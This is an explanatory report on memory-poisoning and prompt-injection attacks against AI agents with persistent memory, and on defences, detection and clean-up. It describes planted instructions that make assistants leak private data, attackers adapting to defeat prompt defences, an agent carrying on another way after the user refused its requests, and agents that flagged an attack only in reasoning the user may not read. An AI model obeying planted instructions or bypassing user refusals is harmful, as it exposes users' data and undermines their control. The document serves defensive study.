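Limiting entries to a short length did not protect Gemini's saved list, because the search found an instruction short enough to fit. The limit would be even less effective against false facts, since one such as "The user prefers this hotel" takes only 27 characters.

Under both storage rules, one or two attacks still succeeded on Gemini. An assistant with no memory also leaked once, and the hostile email was still in the inbox, so the assistant may have read it again. Seeing no successful attacks in 20 cases does not prove that a rule always works, since a rule that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing that result. The assurance for information-flow control comes from a proof, and the tests only confirm that the harness applied the rule correctly.

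### Why the labels hold

Let s be the mark on a session, which starts at 0, and let ℓ(m) be the permanent label on a memory entry m. The harness follows these rules:

- s becomes 1 when the agent reads outside content or retrieves an entry with ℓ(m) = 1
- s never returns to 0 within the session
- ℓ(m) = s at the moment the harness saves m
- the agent may send email only while s = 0

To follow the attacker's instruction, the agent must retrieve the entry that contains it. The harness saved that entry after the agent had read the hostile email, so the entry's label is 1, and retrieving it sets s to 1. The agent can send the data only in a session where s = 0, so the attack cannot succeed.

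This argument holds however the model behaves and however the attacker words the email. A paraphrase gets the same label as the original because the label comes from the session, not the text. Yang and colleagues saw planted instructions copy themselves, and those copies would also get the label, since the agent makes them in a session that has already retrieved a labelled entry.

The proof assumes that the developer has listed every source of outside content and every channel through which data can leave. Das and colleagues' assistant could send data only by email. An assistant that also displays images, opens web addresses or runs searches has more such channels, and the harness has to block all of them in a marked session. A ready-made prompt in a link would also get past the harness, because the prompt arrives as the user's own message. The planted entry stays in memory, where it can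 still bias the agent's advice.

Labels also spread. If a share p of the entries carries the label and the harness retrieves k of them at random, the chance that a session stays unmarked is

(1 − p)^k

If 10% of entries are labelled and a session retrieves eight, the chance that none of the eight is labelled is 43%, so most sessions would lose the ability to send email before the user had opened the inbox. A harness that loads the full list of entries would mark every session as soon as the list held one labelled entry.

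### What stops working

Das and colleagues measured how the rules affected seven kinds of harmless task. The table shows how often Gemini completed each one with similarity search, the most useful of the four memory designs.

| Task | No rule | User's words only | No saving after outside content | Short entries | Information-flow control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall what the user said | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
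| Recall the assistant's own suggestion | 95% | 25% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Recall something from a session that opened the inbox | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Answer an email with text the user supplies | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Answer an email using memory from a session that opened the inbox | 95% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Answer an email using memory from earlier clean sessions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
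| Recall something from long ago | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic mean | 99% | 89% | 71% | 89% | 71% |
| Harmonic mean | 99% | 70% | 0% | 88% | 0% |

Information-flow control made some tasks impossible. Under this rule, the assistant can read an email and draft an answer, but the user has to send it. The average score was 71%, but the harmonic mean was zero. The harmonic mean of n scores is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and it is taken as zero if any score is zero.

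A harmonic mean of zero is a poor measure of how much a particular user loses. The ban on saving after the agent reads outside content also scores zero, although it breaks different tasks. Gemini with full history scored zero even without any rule, because it could not recall things from long ago.

One row of the table does not fit the description of information-flow control. The rule forbids opening the inbox and then sending an email. Answering an email with details from earlier sessions should involve both steps, yet the assistant succeeded every time. If those tasks did not require reading the inbox first, the table understates how much the rule hinders legitimate tasks.

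Das and colleagues suggest weighting the tasks by how people use the assistant. Applied to the table, their weights for someone who mostly uses it for email give a usefulness of 72% under information-flow control and 90% when the harness stores only the user's words. For someone who mostly uses it to remember things, the figures are 90% and 87%. The weights are the researchers' guesses, because no public data shows how people divide their time with such assistants.

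Storing only the user's words looks like the best compromise for an email assistant. It cut the attack's success rates against Gemini from 80–100% to 5–10%, and its main drawback was that the assistant forgot its own suggestions. But it offers less protection when a user pastes in a hostile document, since the harness would store the pasted text as the user's words.

### FIDES and CaMeL

Das and colleagues' labels are crude, because one email marks the whole session. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more precise system from Microsoft. It gives each piece of data one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only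 Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. One policy allows consequential actions only when untrusted data had no part in the decision. Another allows data to be sent only to people with permission to read it.

FIDES can also keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planning model receives only a placeholder for the emails. A second model with no tools writes the summary, and the planning model passes it on without reading it. The emails can make the summary wrong but cannot change who receives it, so the agent can read the emails and send the summary in one session. If the planning model needs an answer from the text, the harness can restrict that answer to yes or no, which limits an attacker's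 influence to one bit.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Attacks got through when its policy checks were switched off. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the loss in completed tasks from defences of this kind at up to 30% on AgentDojo.

CaMeL, an earlier system, is stricter. According to Kolluri and colleagues, its plan cannot depend on anything the tools return. This works for "send these emails to Ben" but not for "do whatever is due today on my to-do list", because the agent must read the list to know what to do. FIDES lets the planning model read hidden text if necessary, but then restricts what the agent may do.

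Both systems trust the user's messages. FIDES also trusts the system prompt by default, and many harnesses put memories there, so a planted entry could be labeled as trusted and steer the plan from the start. The formal model behind FIDES offers a remedy, because it also labels whatever a tool writes to a data store. The memory store would have to keep those labels between sessions, and Das and colleagues' rule adds that requirement.

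Developers can easily forget to label a tool. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES treats data from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public. An agent with an unlabeled memory tool would therefore treat a stranger's text as trusted when it read that text from memory. Microsoft is considering the opposite default.

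*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) labels memory more finely by recording which retrieved entries influenced each new one. The system can then distrust an entry because of the earlier entries it derives from, without distrusting the whole session. It stopped all the attacks in three sets of tests, but these ran on a fixed simulation designed to isolate the mechanism. The guarantee also fails if the system underestimates an entry's influence.

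MemLineage also signs its entries cryptographically, which shows who wrote them and whether anyone has altered them. Signing is little use alone, because it doesn't show that an entry is true. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), attacks using forged records of an agent's past reasoning succeeded 99–100% of the time despite signatures, the same as with no defence. Never relying on memory for a safety decision stopped every attack in that study, but the agent then lost all the time it had saved by legitimately skipping steps.

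### Instructions, screening and majority votes

Telling the model to be careful is much less demanding. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this on assistants that save their own memories, using a plain instruction not to store memories based on outside content, an instruction refined by an automated process, and tags marking outside text as untrusted. They then let the attacker adapt to each defence. The table shows how often four of the six models stored a false memory about conversation, before and after the attacker adapted. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, stored almost none, except that Sonnet stored 21.0% with the plain instruction alone, or 6.6% after the attacker adapted.

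| Model | Plain instruction | Refined instruction | Tags | Plain instruction and tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% → 93.2% | 0.0% → 2.6% | 69.6% → 84.0% | 16.0% → 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% → 90.4% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 1.8% → 2.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6% → 98.8% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4% → 96.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

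The refined instruction worked well on Kimi until the attacker adapted, when the rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. Tags continued to protect Kimi but did little for DeepSeek. A developer therefore has to test a prompt on the exact model in use, against an attacker who knows the prompt, and repeat the test when the model changes. Still, the best prompt for each model removed most of the risk. With the plain and refined instructions, the assistants also still saved what users directly asked them to save.

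A second model can screen the entries instead. *HEAMS* (2026) tested this with the MPBench attacks on a memory system called MilaMem. Without screening, a poisoned memory influenced 60% of answers. When a model checked entries both before storage and after retrieval, this fell to 11%. Dash and colleagues had also found that the best filter they tried missed about a third of attacks.

Harmful entries are hard to screen out because they can look harmless individually, so *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares entries with one another. For each request, it retrieves several related memories and has the model reason from each separately. If one line of reasoning departs from the rest, the system discards the memory behind it and stores the faulty reasoning as a lesson for checking later plans.

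Wei and colleagues report that this method cut attack success by over 95%, and by more than 60% for indirect attacks in which the agent's own mistakes become new memories. The method assumes that most stored entries are legitimate. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that defeats it by filling the store with forged entries that agree with each other, so that the legitimate ones look like the exceptions. A personal assistant may also have too few entries on a topic to compare. If its only entry about hotels is the planted one, no other entry contradicts it.

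Checking each entry's truth and origin may not be enough, even when the check works. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave agents genuine records of past tasks and changed only the selection of records or the order in which the agents combined them into general rules. Either change could make an agent behave badly later. An attacker would need some influence over the selection or order, which the owner of a single web page may not have. The defences Pan and colleagues tried gave only partial protection.

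### Asking the user

A harness can also ask for the user's approval before it saves a memory or sends anything out. If the request to save a memory shows the whole entry, users can easily judge claims about their own preferences. Someone who has never stayed with a hotel chain can see that "the user always books with this chain" is false. It is harder for users to spot a wrong fact about a subject they are trying to learn.

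A user asked to approve an email can spot a theft if the request shows the recipient and the full text. Approval requests would help less against the attacks that spelled out data through a series of ordinary-looking web addresses, since no single address contains the secret.

Both checks depend on users reading the requests, and the evidence on whether they do is poor. Most of it concerns programmers approving an agent's commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission requests; the company's earlier figure was about 93%. Most requests are probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

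In a test by Anthropic, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most manual approvals, so it had an interest in the outcome, but one would expect tired users to block fewer commands as a session goes on. Hyrax also reports that people reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read an occasional important question more carefully than a stream of small ones.

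Approval also fails outside tests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to save a memory would have the same fault if it showed only "Memory updated". Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a practitioner described refusing several requests, only for the agent to carry on another way.

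Labels can reduce the number of approval requests, because the harness can skip the request when they show that nothing untrusted influenced an action. Kolluri and colleagues found that basic information-flow control cut the approvals needed on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Their agent Prudentia, which takes the labels into account when it plans, cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

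Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data once instead of approving each action based on it. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. Once the user vouches for the email, the harness treats its contents as trusted. With persistent memory, anything the agent saves from the email could keep that status in later sessions. A safer design would let the approval expire with the session and store the saved data under the email's original label.

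The user also needs to know why the harness is asking for approval. When FIDES blocks an action, it can ask the user to approve it instead, naming the tool and the label responsible. Microsoft acknowledges that this is still coarse. For a planted memory, a useful request would show the stored entry that marked the session, the date the harness saved it and the page or email it came from. A user about to send a letter to an employer could then see that a months-old insurance guide had triggered the request.

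## How can a poisoned memory be found and removed?

A poisoned memory is hard to find because it often looks like ordinary entries, and the page it came from may no longer exist. Deleting it may not be enough, since the agent may have copied its content into other entries. Reliable clean-up depends on having earlier versions of the memory and records of where each entry came from, so the harness has to start keeping both before an attack.

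### Why users miss a planted entry

After an attack succeeds, the attacker can remove the hidden text from the web page, which may leave the memory entry as the only evidence. Microsoft advises users to delete memories they don't remember creating, but most memories fit that description. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without a request from the user. Users can learn more by asking whether an entry is true and who gains if the assistant acts on it.

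Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. That can reveal a planted entry, but the explanation may omit it. If the attack came through a link with a ready-made prompt, a company's security team can search emails, Teams messages and click logs for the link. Microsoft's search tool covers up to 30 days of raw data. These searches would not find text hidden in a page that the user asked the assistant to read.

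### What each kind of store shows

| Store | What a person can read | What can hide a planted entry |
|---|---|---|
| Text file | Every line, in any text editor | The file's length, or a pointer to instructions in another file |
| List of facts | Every entry, usually in the app's settings | Neutral wording and no recorded source |
| Vector database | The stored text and any dates, with a database tool | The number of entries, since the vectors themselves are unreadable |
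| Graph | Facts and the people or things they connect, sometimes with dates and sources | The division of one instruction into several linked facts |

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared how four memory systems stored the same planted rule. The rule was to share details of a smart home, including its locks, cameras and network, with an after-sales group without asking again. OpenClaw stored it as a numbered rule in MEMORY.md, where anyone reading the file could see it. Mem0 stored it as a database row with timestamps and a vector of 1,536 numbers. A version of Mem0 with a graph also linked the row to names and topics. A-MEM stored the rule in a note with keywords and tags written by a model. The agent obeyed the rule in all four cases.

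Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* that Graphiti's graph records each fact's source, when it became true and, if it no longer holds, when it stopped being true. But Graphiti's search can miss planted text, so anyone checking the graph should read the stored records directly. A user who finds a poisoned entry may still be unable to delete it. Munirathinam (2026) reports in *memorywire* that Cognee, another graph-based system, doesn't give outside programs the identifier they need to delete a single record.

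### What the main assistants show

Hosted assistants now give users some information about which memories shaped a reply. The table draws on help pages from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic (*Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*) and Google (*Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* and *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*).

| Assistant | What the user sees | Main gap |
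|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A list of sources under some replies, which can include chats, saved memories, files and emails | The list may be incomplete, and so may the memory summary |
| Claude | Every memory, by topic, and links to past chats that a reply refers to | Company accounts have no log of a member's memory edits |
| Gemini | A label under a reply that used saved information or past chats | The label is sometimes wrong |
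| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A notice when it saves a memory, and a list of saved memories | Memory changes create no audit log entries |

These features mostly connect a reply to a memory. Tracing an attack also requires a link from the memory to the page or email behind it. Copilot comes closest to providing this, but only for one type of memory. Memories drawn from emails, chats and meetings include links to their sources, according to *Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, itelio's copy of a Microsoft notice. Copilot also merges related saved memories automatically, which could make it harder to tell where an entry came from.

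In ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat that produced it. Deleting the chat before investigating may therefore remove evidence of where a poisoned memory came from but leave the memory in place.

### Comparing local files with earlier versions

A poisoned memory is much easier to find and remove when memories are stored in local text files. A version-control program such as Git keeps earlier versions of a file and shows which lines changed between them. A developer can see when a suspicious line appeared and restore the version from before it.

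A project's history covers only the files in that project, so a general memory file needs its own history. That history should include the agent's settings, since Cisco's malicious package changed both the settings and the memory files. A program running under the user's account could alter the history, so at least one copy should be somewhere that account cannot write.

Users of hosted assistants can do something similar if the service lets them export the assistant's memory. Anthropic includes memories in its data exports, so a Claude user could keep dated exports and compare them. ChatGPT offers version history for saved memories on some plans. In August 2026, Microsoft was still developing a way for companies to keep old versions of Copilot memories and planned to release it in September, according to Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Microsoft Purview* (2026).

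### Does the agent mention the file?

*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested whether coding agents warn developers about a bad memory file. It used 36 programming tasks in C and C++, three for each of 12 classes of security weakness. Each class had two memory files that presented leaving out safety checks as good engineering. One recommended this and the other insisted on it. The agents were Claude Code, run with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode, run with Qwen 3.8 27B and with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

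Claude Code named the memory file in about two thirds of its final messages to the developer. In one, it wrote that it had added no extra checks because of an instruction in CLAUDE.md, and warned that malformed input could still cause a fault. OpenCode almost never named the file in its final message. It named the file far more often in its reasoning, which a developer may not read. In 18 sessions it called the file an attack in its reasoning, but it named the file in the final message of only four of them.

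Recognising the attack did not reliably protect the code. In three of the 18 sessions, the code was insecure even though the same task done without a memory file had produced secure code. In one of these, DeepSeek decided to ignore the file and still wrote insecure code. The reverse change, from insecure to secure code, occurred in two sessions.

The study doesn't show that the files caused the insecure code. Each agent did each task only once per condition, and the code can vary between runs. Of 204 comparisons between code written with and without a memory file, 30 differed in security, and the code written with the file was the secure one in 15 of those 30. The share of secure code changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

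A memory file may have shaped an agent's code even if the agent's final message doesn't mention the file. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to review memory files the way they review code, and to run security tests on what the agent writes. A planted rule may remain even after the agent clearly warns about it. Claude Opus 4.7 told users about such a rule but usually left it in the file.

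### Stopping the leak and finding the first bad write

Someone who suspects a planted memory should first stop the agent from sending anything out by cutting its network access or disconnecting its email and other accounts, and by stopping any scheduled tasks. They should then pause the memory and save a copy before changing anything. Pausing Claude's memory keeps the entries without using them, whereas a reset deletes them permanently. One ChatGPT option both turns memory off and deletes the remembered information, which could destroy evidence.

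The next job is to find the first bad write. Yang and colleagues did this in their tests by comparing copies of the memory from before and after a session, which reveals both new entries and old ones that the session changed. With many saved copies, the user can check the middle one and then keep halving the range. If the latest of n copies contains the bad entry, finding the first one that does takes at most

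⌈log₂ n⌉

checks, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 100 daily copies, that is seven. The method assumes that the entry stayed in the memory once it was there, and that the user can recognise it even if an earlier version had different wording.

Sometimes the user has seen the harm but can't tell which memory caused it. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much each memory contributed to the harmful behaviour, looks for memories that fit poorly with the rest, and uses both results to rank suspect memories for removal. In two sets of tests, removing the suspect memories substantially reduced the attack's success.

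### Why deleting one entry can leave a copy

Suppose that the harness had kept the records below for Hanna, whose assistant picked up a hostile instruction from a guide to home insurance.

| Entry | Saved | Source | Made from | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | Insurance guide | None | Put Hanna's health details in an image address |
| 2 | 10 March | Hanna | None | Hanna likes short letters |
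| 3 | 12 April | Assistant's notes | 1 and 2 | How to write Hanna's letters: keep them short and add the image |
| 4 | 20 April | Assistant's notes | 3 | A template for letters to her employer, with the image |
| 5 | 2 May | Hanna | None | Her sister's birthday is in June |

If Hanna deletes only entry 1, the assistant can still load entry 3 or 4 the next time she writes a letter, and her private details will leak again. To find every copy, let B₀ be the set of entries she knows are bad, here just entry 1, and let P(m) be the entries from which the harness made entry m. She then repeats

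Bᵢ₊₁ = Bᵢ ∪ {m : P(m) ∩ Bᵢ ≠ ∅}

which adds every entry made from something already in the set. The first round adds entry 3, the second adds entry 4 and the third adds nothing, so she stops. She deletes entries 1, 3 and 4 and keeps the other two.

If Hanna had only the dates, she would have to suspect everything saved since 3 March, including the two harmless entries. The method would take more work if her preference for short letters existed only in entry 3, because she would have to rewrite that entry instead of deleting it.

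Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems they tested.

### How well clean-up works in tests

Agents are not very good at cleaning their own memory. Chen and colleagues tested 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model by giving poisoned agents a general request to repair their memory, without naming the bad entry. On average, the agents removed the planted content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, kept all the required good memories in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%.

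The success of the repair depended heavily on the agent software. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, OpenClaw repaired the memory properly in 93% of cases and Hermes in 24%. A user who asks an agent to clean up its memory should therefore compare the result with the saved copy.

Records of origin help more than scanning the text. Munirathinam planted 30 hostile entries in a memory store and compared seven ways of removing them. The score combined the share of poison removed (E), the share of useful memory kept (U) and resistance to the poison's return (R):

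score = 2EU / (E + U) × R

Doing nothing scores zero because E is zero, and wiping the whole store scores zero because U is zero. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored best, at 0.64. Filters for suspicious content scored 0.036 because they were built to find attack patterns and leaked secrets, while the planted text looked like plausible facts.

No automatic method could remove an instruction embedded in an otherwise true memory from a trusted source without also deleting useful memories. Munirathinam's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. Users can also preview the tool's deletions and, by default, undo them. He built both the tool and the benchmark, so the 0.64 figure needs independent confirmation.

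*Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, a 2026 paper on memory repair, proposes a more gradual method called DREAM, which lets suspicious memories fade while reinforcing good ones. This may save useful information, but an agent could follow an instruction to steal passwords before that memory fades.

Marking an entry as invalid may not stop the agent from using it. Shen and colleagues tested five memory systems that held an outdated policy and its replacement. Two systems returned both policies and always ranked the outdated one higher. The agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The test used ordinary company policies rather than planted text, but a poisoned entry marked as invalid could be retrieved the same way. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies incomplete removal as the central risk at this stage.

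### Restoring the memory and replacing credentials

It is safest to start by restoring a version of the memory saved before the first bad write. Hanna would restore the version from 2 March, then add back entries 2 and 5, which she wrote herself. She should also remove the hostile text wherever the assistant might read it again. For ChatGPT, that can mean deleting saved memories, chats and uploaded files and disconnecting apps. Google tells Gemini users to both delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app that holds the information, because Gemini could find it again in either place.

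The user should replace passwords and access keys last, because an agent that is still poisoned could leak the new ones. If the user knows that an attacker has a key, they should cancel it immediately and keep its replacement away from the agent until the clean-up is finished. They should replace every password and key the agent could read between the first bad write and the moment it lost its outbound channels, although stolen private information, such as a diagnosis or a letter, can't be replaced.

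### Records to keep before an attack

Hanna's recovery depended on the harness recording each entry's source, the time it was saved and the earlier entries it was based on. The harness should write these records itself, because a model can lose track of where a statement came from. It should also store them where the agent cannot change them.

The content of a memory can also expire. Chen and colleagues give the example of a payment instruction in a supplier's document that is valid only until 30 June. If the agent saves the instruction without that date, it keeps following it in July and pays the wrong account.

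A record of each retrieval is useful too. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) compares memory systems by whether they track an entry's origin when they save it and when they retrieve it. A record made when the entry is saved helps the user find the page behind an attack. A retrieval record shows which sessions loaded the planted entry. Together with a log of the agent's actions, it also shows what private data the agent may have sent.

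The precision of the "made from" record depends on the harness. If the harness loads the whole memory into every session, it may have to list every existing entry as a possible origin of each new one. Hanna would then have to suspect everything saved after the first bad write, just as she would if she had only the dates.
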